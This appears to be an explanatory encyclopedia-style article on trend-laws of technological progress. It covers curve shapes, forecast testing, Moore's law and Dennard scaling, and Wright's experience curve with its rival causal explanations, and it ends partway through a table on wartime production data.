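# General Laws of Technological Progress and Their Forecasting Record

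## What a trend-law claims and how it can be tested

A general law of technological progress, or trend-law, is a simple formula fitted to past data on a technology or a whole economy. Its proponents believe it also governs future change, and they use it to make forecasts. The best known is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. An older one dates from 1936, when the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls in a regular way as manufacturers build more of them. Later forecasters extended the idea to computing as a whole, world population, world economic output and AI.

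Claiming a law requires different evidence from fitting a curve. A curve that fits an industry's prices from 1980 to 2020 describes only those forty years. Whether it will also fit the price in 2035 depends on what caused prices to fall and whether those causes continue. The philosopher Karl Popper made this point against theories of history. He held that a law is universal, while a trend belongs to one stretch of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He also argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, on which new technology depends.

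Technology forecasters argue that they can estimate the average pace of improvement without foreseeing the next invention. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how reliably trends continue. They made forecasts for 53 technologies as if from past dates and recorded the errors. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. A good forecasting record does not make a trend a law in Popper's sense, because it does not explain why the trend holds.

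### Four shapes

Most trend-laws use one of four curves. In the formulas below, y is the quantity of interest, t is time in years, and e is Euler's number. The other letters, apart from x, are constants that the forecaster chooses to fit the curve to the data.

Plotting the same data on different axes helps tell the curves apart. On ordinary axes, equal distances stand for equal amounts. Semi-logarithmic axes have a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Log-log axes have logarithmic scales in both directions.

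| Shape | Formula | Ordinary axes | Semi-logarithmic axes | Log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = a × 2^(t/d) | Climbs ever more steeply | Straight line | Bends upward |
| Power law (falling cost) | y = a × x^(−b) | Drops steeply, then flattens into a long tail | Falls ever more gently | Straight line |
| Hyperbolic | y = a/(T − t)^k | Turns vertical at date T | Bends upward, vertical at T | Bends upward, vertical at T |
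| Logistic | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | S-shape | Straight at first, then bends over to flat | S-shape |

In the exponential formula, d is the doubling time, which is constant. In the power law, x is usually something other than time. In Wright's law, for example, x is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, and each doubling of x cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage.

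Hyperbolic growth is superexponential, which means that its percentage growth rate rises over time. In the simplest case, where k equals 1, a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches infinity at year 34.3 takes 17.1 years to double the first time, 8.6 the second and 4.3 the third, because each doubling takes half of the remaining time. The date T, when the formula reaches infinity, is called a finite-time singularity, and no real quantity can follow the formula all the way there. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* describes the most famous case, in which the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected in 1960, evidently as a joke, that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

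The logistic curve has a ceiling, K, and a midpoint, m, the date at which the quantity reaches half of K. Absolute growth is fastest at m and slows afterwards. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, lists the logistic and the Gompertz as the two S-curves that forecasters use most. Growth on the Gompertz curve starts to slow before the quantity reaches half of its ceiling.

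### Five accounts of what drives progress

The shape of a trend does not identify its cause, and proponents of trend-laws disagree mainly about causes. The literature contains five families of these laws.

Steady exponential laws, modeled on Moore's law, tie progress to the passage of time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, describe progress under Moore's law as inexorable, meaning that it does not depend on things people control, such as research and development. Wright's law, or the experience curve, ties progress to production, on the theory that people learn by making things and that cumulative production measures their effort. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed a law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so the pace of progress keeps rising.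 Under hyperbolic laws, more people or more output yield more ideas, which in turn speed up growth. Roodman (2026), who fits a hyperbolic model to gross world product (the world's total annual economic output), concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Proponents of S-curves, among them Cesare Marchetti and Theodore Modis, emphasize limits. In their view, a technology grows until it fills its market or reaches a physical barrier, and then another may take over.

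Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If an industry halves its output for ten years, its costs will fall more slowly than before under Wright's law, but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. When production grows at a steady rate, both laws can fit the same record of costs, so the record alone cannot show which law is right about the cause.

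### Why early data cannot settle the shape

Suppose a quantity is 1, 2, 4 and 8 at years 0, 10, 20 and 30. The obvious curve is an exponential with a doubling time of ten years, y = 2^(t/10). A logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of 1,000, y = 1000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t/10)), passes close to all four points. A cubic polynomial, y = (s³ + 5s + 6)/6, where s is the number of decades, fits them exactly.

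| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 60 | 506 |
| Cubic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 42 | 176 |

At year 30 the logistic curve is less than one percent below the exponential, and few technology records are accurate to one percent. By year 100 the exponential is twice as high as the logistic.

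The exponential and logistic curves start out alike because the term 999 × 2^(−t/10) is at first much larger than the 1 added to it, and without that 1 the logistic formula is an exponential. The ceiling has almost no effect on the early values as long as the midpoint shifts to keep the starting value the same. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to a million in this way leaves the value at year 30 at about 8, but the value at year 100 becomes 1,023.

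More data from the same early stretch do not help much. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, simulated a case in which the curve was known to be logistic and only its constants were unknown. The true ceiling was 1 and the midpoint was at time 0. Cook drew 16 readings from between times −5 and −2, added random errors, and used a standard fitting program to estimate the curve. The program found no answer with these readings or with readings up to the midpoint. With readings up to time 2 it returned an answer, but the ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With readings up to time 3 the range shrank to 0.90 to 1.18. Cook's errors were large relative to the earliest values, which made the task harder, but a reader of the post reported a run with 10,000 early readings that estimated the growth rate well and still left the ceiling and the midpoint uncertain.

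A careful forecaster should not always assume a bend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) collects cases in which forecasters predicted the bend too early. Year after year, one series of energy forecasts showed additions of solar power levelling off, but solar power kept growing. To predict when a trend will bend, a forecaster needs information from outside the curve, such as the number of people an epidemic can still infect or the top speed a type of jet engine allows.

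### Fit, forecast and baseline

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data that the forecaster used to choose its constants. It is the easiest evidence to produce and among the weakest, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can match any set of data points, as the cubic does with its four constants and four points. Overfitting means adjusting a formula so closely to chance variations in past data that its forecasts get worse.

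Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advises forecasters not to choose a time-series model by its in-sample fit. He gives the example of a fictional analyst who studied sales of caribou chips in 31 countries. The analyst searched 30 possible explanatory variables, kept eight, dropped three awkward countries, and arrived at a model that accounted for 85 percent of the variation, although all the data came from a table of random digits. A close fit to real data can be just as misleading. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* reports that a hyperbola matches estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly, but that curve reaches infinity in 2005. The problem also arises in AI forecasting. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses in-sample error to rank an S-curve above an exponential because there are so few AI models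 to compare.

An out-of-sample test compares a curve's predictions with data that were not used to fit it. The cleanest version is to publish a forecast and wait for the outcome. Since that can take decades, researchers mostly use hindcasts. They choose a past date, fit the formula only to earlier data, and forecast what followed. The chosen date is the forecast origin, and the time from it to the year being forecast is the horizon. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes a fixed origin from a rolling one, which moves forward step by step and so gives many tests from one series. Nagy and colleagues used rolling origins to test six formulas on 62 technologies. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so an overestimate by a factor of three counts the same for a cheap product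 as for an expensive one.

A forecast's error means little without a baseline, a forecast so simple that any serious method ought to beat it. The usual baseline assumes no change, so that next year will be the same as this year. This is harder to beat than it sounds. Armstrong cites a study of 98 annual series of consumer product sales in which the no-change forecast did as well as any of five other extrapolation methods. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that for a pure random walk, where each value is the last one plus a random shock, no change is the best forecast in theory, and any method that appears to beat it has been lucky. For a quantity that is clearly moving, a fairer baseline assumes that the latest change will repeat.

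The worked example shows that a forecast can do well on these tests at a horizon of 30 years and still be far off at 70. Suppose the true path is the logistic curve with the ceiling of 1,000, and a forecaster at year 30 fits an exponential to the four readings so far. The forecast for year 60 is 63, against a true value of 60. A no-change forecast gives 8, and adding the last decade's increase three more times gives 20, so the exponential is far more accurate than either baseline. For year 100 the exponential gives about 1,000, double the true value, and it still beats both baselines. Repeating the last decade's percentage change would also have given 63 for year 60, without appealing to a law.

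One weakness of hindcasts is that the researcher already knows the outcome and may unintentionally pick formulas that fit it. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeats the statistician Chris Chatfield's list of unfair ways to improve a test, which include trying several models and keeping whichever best predicts the test data. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) denies that holding back data is the best guard against overfitting, because it discards information. To choose between models, he prefers to fit each one to all the data and penalize it for every constant it uses, which would count against the cubic. He does allow that tests on held-back data can show how well rival methods would have predicted in the past, which is the main question for a trend-law. Farmer and Lafond add that out-of-sample tests matter most when the model is wrong, and that no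 simple formula is likely to be the true model of technological change.

### Forecasts by date and conditional forecasts

Trend-laws also differ in what they forecast. Moore's law gives the cost in a given year, while Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of cumulative production. Forecasts from Wright's law are therefore conditional, meaning that they assume the future value of another quantity. To forecast the cost in a given year, a forecaster must first predict production, and any error in that prediction carries over into the cost forecast. The formulas that relate an AI model's errors to the computing power used to train it are conditional in the same way.

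Popper thought conditional predictions were typical of science. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse only because they combine conditional laws with known facts about the solar system, which is isolated and repeats itself, unlike an industry. A conditional law can still be more useful than an unconditional one. A government weighing a subsidy wants to know how far the price of solar panels will fall if factories build twice as many, and Moore's law can't answer that because it predicts from time alone.

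The distinction affects whether a hindcast is fair. If researchers test Wright's law with the actual production figures from the forecast period, they use information that no forecaster had at the time, which is another item on Chatfield's list. This is a legitimate test of the conditional claim that a given amount of production brings a given cost. But comparing its forecast of a product's cost in 2035 with that of Moore's law is fair only if the researchers forecast production too.

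## Moore's law and steady exponential improvement

Under a steady exponential law, a technology improves by roughly the same percentage every year, whatever its engineers are working on. Proponents such as Farmer and Lafond accept that particular causes explain why a cost rose or fell in a given year, but they think a forecaster needs only the current cost and its average rate of change.

The idea comes from computer chips. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many components, mostly transistors, which are the tiny switches that do the computing.

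### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, because they shared the cost of the silicon and the package. Beyond a certain number, defects ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose again. Moore estimated that the number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

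The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through just five points, from 1959 to 1964. Extending the line to 1975 gave 65,000 components, which is 16 doublings from the single transistor of 1959. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) quotes his later remark that he had "blindly extrapolated", but he did check the forecast against physics. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at the dimensions manufacturers could already achieve, and he argued that heat would not be an obstacle.

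Thirty years later, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, compared the forecast with the outcome. The most complex chip on the market in 1975 was a memory with about 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted, because the number of components had doubled nine times over the decade instead of ten. His forecast was off by a factor of two, whereas a no-change forecast would have been off by a factor of about 500.

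By then Moore had already revised his forecast. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold growth expected under annual doubling into three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", much of which consisted of removing wasted space between components. He saw no reason for the growth in chip size or the shrinking of lines to slow down soon. But he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness, because the newest memories had almost no wasted space left. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

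Moore correctly predicted that growth would slow, but it slowed earlier than he expected. He had chosen a later date because he knew that Intel, which he had since co-founded, was preparing memories of the same type with four and sixteen times the capacity. Intel never sold them because alpha particles from the packaging material erased the stored charge, and growth slowed at once. Moore concluded in 1995 that he should have trusted his calculation over his inside knowledge. Larger chips and finer lines had together raised complexity 640-fold in 16 years, doubling it about every 21 months, and growth stayed close to that rate for the next two decades. The five data points from 1965 showed no sign of a slowdown. Moore predicted it by examining what had caused the growth and how much more each cause could contribute.

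### Which versions of the law held

Moore remarked in 1995 that his law had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that plots as a straight line on semi-logarithmic paper. The doubling time also varies. The popular figure of 18 months comes from memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every three years from the mid-1970s. Four different quantities have been called Moore's law, and they improved together for decades before their rates diverged.

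| Quantity | Pace in the best decades | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling about every two years | Still close to that line, with several pieces of silicon in one package |
| Transistors per unit of area | Doubling every two to three years | About 20% in three years |
| Clock speed | Up about 40% per generation | Nearly flat since 2003–04 |
| Cost per transistor | Down 20–30% a year | Flat since about 2012 for many buyers |

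Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,250 transistors. Rubin, an AI processor that NVIDIA launched in 2026, has 336 billion. That is 27 doublings in 55 years, or one every two years. Counting from the 1975 memory chip instead gives one every 2.2 years. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives 208 billion for Rubin's 2024 predecessor, Blackwell, so the latest increase was smaller, at 62 percent in about two years. Rubin also consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so it is not one chip in Moore's sense.

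The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC (2025) announced that its A14 process, due in 2028, would fit a little over 20 percent more logic into a given area than its N2 process of 2025. TSMC (2026) then announced A13, a variant of A14 due in 2029 that needs 6 percent less area for the same logic. At this pace, logic density would take about eleven years to double. The process names make progress look faster than it is. N2 stands for two nanometers, but neighboring transistor gates in that class of process are about 45 nanometers apart.

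TSMC has kept to part of its schedule. In July 2026 it confirmed that mass production of A14 would start in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026), but TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that an intermediate process, A16, has slipped from 2026 to 2027. The company is now increasing the number of transistors per package mainly by adding silicon. It makes packages 5.5 times as large as a single exposure and plans to reach 14 times in 2028, with room for about ten large computing dies. The number of transistors per package can therefore keep doubling for some years while density barely improves, but the buyer has to pay for the extra silicon.

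For decades, smaller transistors also ran faster without producing more heat per unit of area, a pattern called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. Shortening a transistor by 30 percent in each direction halves its area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, and also halves its power use. The smaller transistor also switches in 30 percent less time, which allows a clock speed about 40 percent higher. Because power and area fall together, the heat per square millimeter stays the same, so a chipmaker could double the number of transistors and run them all faster without overheating the chip.

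*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) dates the end of rapid growth in clock speeds to 2003–04. The power that transistors needed no longer fell in step with their size, and chipmakers could not remove the extra heat without expensive cooling. Intel's fastest processors stayed at or below about 4 gigahertz for more than a decade, and AMD's 2024 desktop processors reached 5.7 gigahertz. If clock speeds had kept rising 40 percent every two years from 4 gigahertz in 2004, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2024.

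Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a task only when programmers can split it into parts that run at the same time, and any part they cannot split limits the gain. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved on standard tests of everyday computing tasks by about 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 percent from 2000 to 2004, and 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. An industry planning document, IRDS (2016), projected speed gains of only 9 to 22 percent per generation between 2015 and 2030, depending on the wiring. TSMC's A14 process offers up to 15 percent more speed at the same power, or up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Dennard scaling would have provided both 40 percent more speed and half the power.

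Flamm calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the cost of processing a unit of silicon area by the area the transistor occupies. Each new generation of manufacturing technology halved that area. Processing became more expensive with each generation, but manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers (the silicon discs on which they make many chips together), which brought the cost per unit of area back down. As a result, the cost of a transistor fell about 21 percent a year when generations came every three years, and almost 30 percent when they came every two.

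The industry last enlarged its wafers around 2002, to 300 millimeters across. It expected 450-millimeter wafers about ten years later but never introduced them. Evidence on transistor costs since then conflicts. Intel told shareholders that between 2002 and 2014 its processing cost per unit of area rose about 2.5-fold while the area per transistor fell by 96 percent, leaving the cost of a transistor at roughly a tenth of its 2002 level. Flamm doubts the precision of these figures because the reported shrinkage was identical over five generations, as if Intel had calculated it from a trend. Companies that buy their chips from contract manufacturers, including NVIDIA, AMD and Qualcomm, complained that costs had stopped falling around 2012. NVIDIA and AMD skipped a generation of graphics chips and waited five years for the next. Flamm concludes from prices across the industry that the decline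 in cost had slowed greatly.

Later evidence favors the buyers' account. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Google's Milind Shah in which the cost per transistor had not fallen since the 28-nanometer generation of 2012. The analyst firm Creative Strategies estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that this cost is now rising with N2 and A16, though that is not a manufacturer's figure. Moore's 1965 forecast concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. The version that has lasted covers only the number of components and omits the economic reason he gave for the growth.

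### Roadmaps as coordination

One explanation for the law's long success is that chipmakers treated it as a plan. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, measuring tools and design software, which different companies develop over many years. These need to be ready at about the same time, because a supplier that finishes early has no customers and a late one delays everyone. If all the suppliers expect the next generation in two years, each can safely invest to meet that date, and their investment helps make the expectation come true.

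Flamm describes how the industry turned the forecast into an informal timetable and later into a formal one. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a national roadmap explicitly to speed up new generations, and this grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. New generations arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, then about every two. If the industry had been following a natural rate of progress, it would have had no reason to change pace just as it changed its plan. Competition may explain part of the change, since Intel had fallen behind the makers of memory chips in the late 1980s and adopted a two-year cycle to catch up while the others still took three.

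By Flamm's dating, the two-year cycle ended in 2014, even though the industry was still publishing its international roadmap. Intel then needed about five years for its next generation. Moore had expected money to become the constraint. A typical production tool cost Intel about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. He also extended the industry's growth trend and found that chips would make up about 1 percent of world output by 2005, 10 percent by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. Since that was absurd, he reasoned, revenue growth would have to slow, and companies would no longer be able to afford the old rate of progress.

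Coordination also weakens the law's forecasting record as evidence. Outcomes usually test a forecast because the forecaster did not cause them. When companies spend billions to meet a forecast, its success partly reflects their determination and is less reliable evidence that a similar trend would hold in an industry without a shared timetable. Coordination cannot fully explain the trend, though, because the doubling from 1959 to 1965 came before anyone had stated the law, and many industries with no such roadmap also show steady exponential improvement.

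### The research behind each doubling

The doubling time stayed constant, but each doubling took more research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth rate each researcher produces. Since the growth rate had stayed about the same, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of roughly 7 percent a year over about four decades.

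*Equitable Growth's Must-Read*, a post by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, objects to describing the growing number of people needed for each doubling of chip density as ideas getting harder to find. Density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first. The post argues that it is hardly surprising for such a step to need many times as many people, and that economists have no good reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder", because whether progress has become harder depends on whether one counts percentage or absolute gains. It does not defend a law stated in calendar time, because such a law predicts a constant percentage gain in each period.

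Moore's law has no term for research effort. If Bloom and colleagues are right, its rate stayed constant because research effort rose about as fast as research productivity fell. By their estimates, an industry with today's research productivity but only as many researchers as in the early 1970s would take about 36 years to double transistor density, instead of two. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore also assuming, usually without saying so, that research effort will keep growing at about 7 percent a year. That assumption is easier to question than the trend line itself, because companies have to find the people and the money.

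### The generalized law

The broader position drops transistors altogether. In its general form, Moore's law is

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost of one unit of a technology after t years, p(0) is its cost at the start, and μ (mu) is a constant rate of change. When μ is negative, the cost falls. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to μ of about −0.105 and halves the cost every six and a half years. Researchers fit a separate μ to each technology. Farmer and Lafond also add random shocks that accumulate over time, which turns the formula into a random walk with drift and lets them estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be.

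The strongest evidence for the general law is the range of technologies it fits. Hard drives improved exponentially although their capacity depends on different physics from that of transistors. Nagy and colleagues examined 62 industries, from beer, aluminum and manganese to aircraft and solar cells. Jessika Trancik, a co-author of the study, told MIT News that information technologies improve fastest but that many energy technologies also show sustained exponential improvement. Roadmaps and Dennard scaling might explain the pattern if it appeared only in chips. The wider pattern suggests that steady percentage improvement has a more general cause, although the formula does not show what that cause is.

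Solar power is a striking case outside computing. According to Farmer and Lafond, a solar module, the panel without its mounting and wiring, cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. After adjustment for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. It has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, but the average from 1956 to 2013 was about 13 percent, which implies about 16 percent a year before 1980. A forecaster who had fitted μ to the first 24 years would have expected a much faster fall than the one that followed.

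Other ways of making electricity have done far worse. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and was about the same around 2013 as in 1890. Nuclear power began commercially in the same decade as solar, and the cost of its electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled. These figures cover different parts of the cost. The coal figures are for fuel alone, and the cost of building coal-fired power stations has dropped considerably since the early twentieth century. The solar figures cover only the modules, and the rest of the installation has become cheaper more slowly.

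Coal and nuclear power refute the claim that every technology gets steadily cheaper, but they are consistent with the formula, because μ can be zero, as for coal, or positive, as for nuclear power. Proponents can even cite nuclear power in the formula's favor, since for several decades experts predicted American nuclear costs about three times too low, and anyone extending the rising trend would have been less likely to make that error. However, the formula does not explain why solar modules became cheaper and reactors did not, so forecasters have to estimate μ from each technology's own past. For a new technology with only a few years of data, the formula predicts exponential change but gives no reliable rate. Farmer and Lafond also suggest that the constant rate may be a fair approximation only over about 50 years or less, since studies of computing over longer periods find that the rate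 itself increased.

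## Wright's law and learning from production

Under Wright's law, an industry improves through production, and time matters only because units accumulate, so an industry that stopped producing would also stop improving.

### Wright's aircraft and the formula

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1922 he began studying how cost varies with quantity, and he published his results in 1936, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967). He found that average labor per aircraft fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the number of aircraft. Material and overhead costs per aircraft also fell with quantity. The curve for total cost changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 aircraft.

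Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* points out that the larger of those numbers lay far beyond Wright's data, which covered fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another. Wright gave several reasons for the fall. Workers became more proficient, and fewer design changes disrupted them. Each aircraft carried a smaller share of the time spent setting up machines, and better tooling allowed the factory to use less skilled labor. Mishina notes that Adam Smith explained the productivity of a pin factory in almost the same way in 1776. Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) adds that Wright avoided the term "learning curve" and that only one of his explanations clearly involves learning. The others could equally describe the ordinary advantages of a large factory.

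The formula is

c = a × x^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20 percent fall this factor must be 0.8, so the exponent −b is log2(0.8), or −0.32. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate. Engineers often describe a learning rate of 20 percent as an 80 percent curve. On such a curve, as Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explains, the fourth aircraft takes 80 percent as much labor as the second, the eighth takes 80 percent as much as the fourth, and the tenth takes less than half as much as the first.

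Wright applied the formula to the average cost of all the units made so far, while many later users apply it to the cost of the latest unit. These two costs can differ widely. In an example from GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a US government guide to estimating costs, the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each and the first 20 an average of $90, so the second 10 cost an average of $80.

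The first doubling takes one extra unit, but an industry that has made a million units must make another million to cut its cost by the next 20 percent. The speed of progress therefore depends on how fast production grows. If cumulative production grows 25 percent a year, the cost falls about 7 percent a year, since 1.25^(−0.32) is 0.93. With 50 percent growth, it falls about 12 percent. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cumulative production doubles in the year after its first, then takes two years to double again, then four, so its costs fall ever more slowly.

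Learning rates vary widely between products. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) cites the economist William Nordhaus, who regards values of the exponent b between 0 and 0.5 as realistic. At the upper end, cost falls 29 percent with each doubling of cumulative production.

### Why Wright's law and Moore's law look alike

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws give the same curve when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g, so that x = x₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

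c = a × x₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

The part before the last term is the initial cost, and the last term is the generalized Moore's law with μ = −bg. In the example above, b is 0.32 and g is 0.223, the continuous rate that corresponds to 25 percent a year. This makes μ about −0.072, again a fall of about 7 percent a year. The costs therefore follow both an exact exponential in time and an exact power law in cumulative production.

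Nagy and colleagues estimated b, g and μ separately for each of their 62 technologies and found that b was close to the rate of cost decline, μ, divided by g. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

Yearly fluctuations in production do little to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law, because a single year barely changes cumulative production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how the size of forecast errors depends on these fluctuations. Even if Wright's law is true, its forecasts will be clearly better than those of Moore's law only where the growth of production varies a great deal. In their data on 51 products, production usually followed a fairly smooth exponential.

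### Why the choice matters to buyers

If a subsidy speeds up production, the product gets cheaper sooner under Wright's law but not under Moore's. For example, a product that costs $100, with a learning rate of 20 percent and cumulative production growing 25 percent a year, would cost about $70 after five years under both laws. If a subsidy raised that growth to 50 percent a year, the cost after five years would be about $52 under Wright's law but still about $70 under Moore's.

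Henderson writes in *The Experience Curve* that the Boston Consulting Group introduced that name in 1966 to distinguish the fall in overall cost from the familiar fall in labor hours. By 1968 Henderson was claiming that costs fell 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, without limit. If that were true, a company that outsold its rivals early could keep its costs below theirs. Thompson argues that economists have too little direct evidence to support such strategies.

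The idea still guides spending on new technologies. Goff, in *Understanding learning curves*, cites a plan by the payments company Stripe to place early orders for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, to bring down their cost. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) adapts investment portfolio theory to technologies whose future cost depends on how much the investor buys now. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's formula to project the cost of later fusion power plants from the cost of the first. No fusion industry exists from which to measure a learning rate, so the method assumes one and treats it as uncertain.

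### What else could produce the curve

These plans assume that production causes the fall in cost. The curve alone doesn't establish that, and economists have proposed at least four mechanisms that would produce the curve.

Learning by doing is the most familiar explanation for Wright's law. Hirschmann supports it by comparing learning rates across kinds of work. They were about 20 percent where hand assembly made up three-quarters of the labor, about 15 percent where hand assembly and machine work were equal, and about 10 percent where machines did three-quarters of the work. He reasoned that when machines do more of the work, fewer people are involved and there is less to learn.

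It is less clear who does the learning. Mishina studied the Boeing factory in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber, where each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labor in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina attributes the reduction to the way the factory organized production. An airframe spent about a month and a half in the plant in late 1942 and half a month in 1944, and a building equipped for 75 aircraft a month turned out 362. Workers' experience can hardly explain the reduction, because experienced men left for the war or became supervisors, and by early 1944 Boeing had replaced many of them with women who had worked in a factory for only a year or two. New machinery can't explain it either, since almost all of it was in place by the end of 1942.

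Economies of scale are a rival explanation. Hirschmann notes that a plant with twice the capacity may cost only about 1.6 times as much to build, which makes it about 19 percent cheaper per unit of capacity. If plants grew in step with cumulative production, scale alone would produce very close to an 80 percent curve. The Seattle factory is one case against this explanation, because its output grew nearly fivefold beyond planned capacity without a matching expansion.

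Research spending also lowers costs, and it often grows alongside production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a curve with production as its only variable attributes all the savings from research to learning by doing. Expected production may also encourage research, since a company that expects to make more of a product has more reason to improve it. But Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others that favors Moore's law, in which costs fell exponentially even where accumulated experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

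The last possibility is that falling costs cause the growth in production, because cheaper goods sell better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by Nordhaus to show how this can be mistaken for learning. Suppose that nobody learns anything from production, and that costs fall 5 percent a year because of advances elsewhere. Production grows 10 percent a year for unrelated reasons, and another 5 percent because each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by 1 percent. Costs then fall 5 percent for every 15 percent that production grows. On log-log axes this gives a straight line with a slope of about minus one-third, which looks like a learning rate of 21 percent, even though subsidizing production would not lower costs.

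Economists can try to correct for this by adding a time trend to the regression, to account for improvement that would have happened anyway. But when production grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative production also grows almost linearly with time, so the regression can't separate the effect of production from the time trend. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend changed some estimates of b more than tenfold.

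### American war production as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues studied US military production in the Second World War because price did not drive demand and production did not grow exponentially. The armed forces ordered the equipment that the fighting required. In 1940 price was among the government's twelve criteria for placing contracts, but the three criteria of March 1942 concerned only fast delivery and the best use of factories and machines. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production no longer rose in step with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed for each car kept falling.

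The researchers assembled three sets of records. The first gave monthly labor hours for 152 products, mostly aircraft. The second gave an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products, drawn partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third gave price indices for branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with a steady monthly trend.

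| Records | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 products | 14% | 33% |
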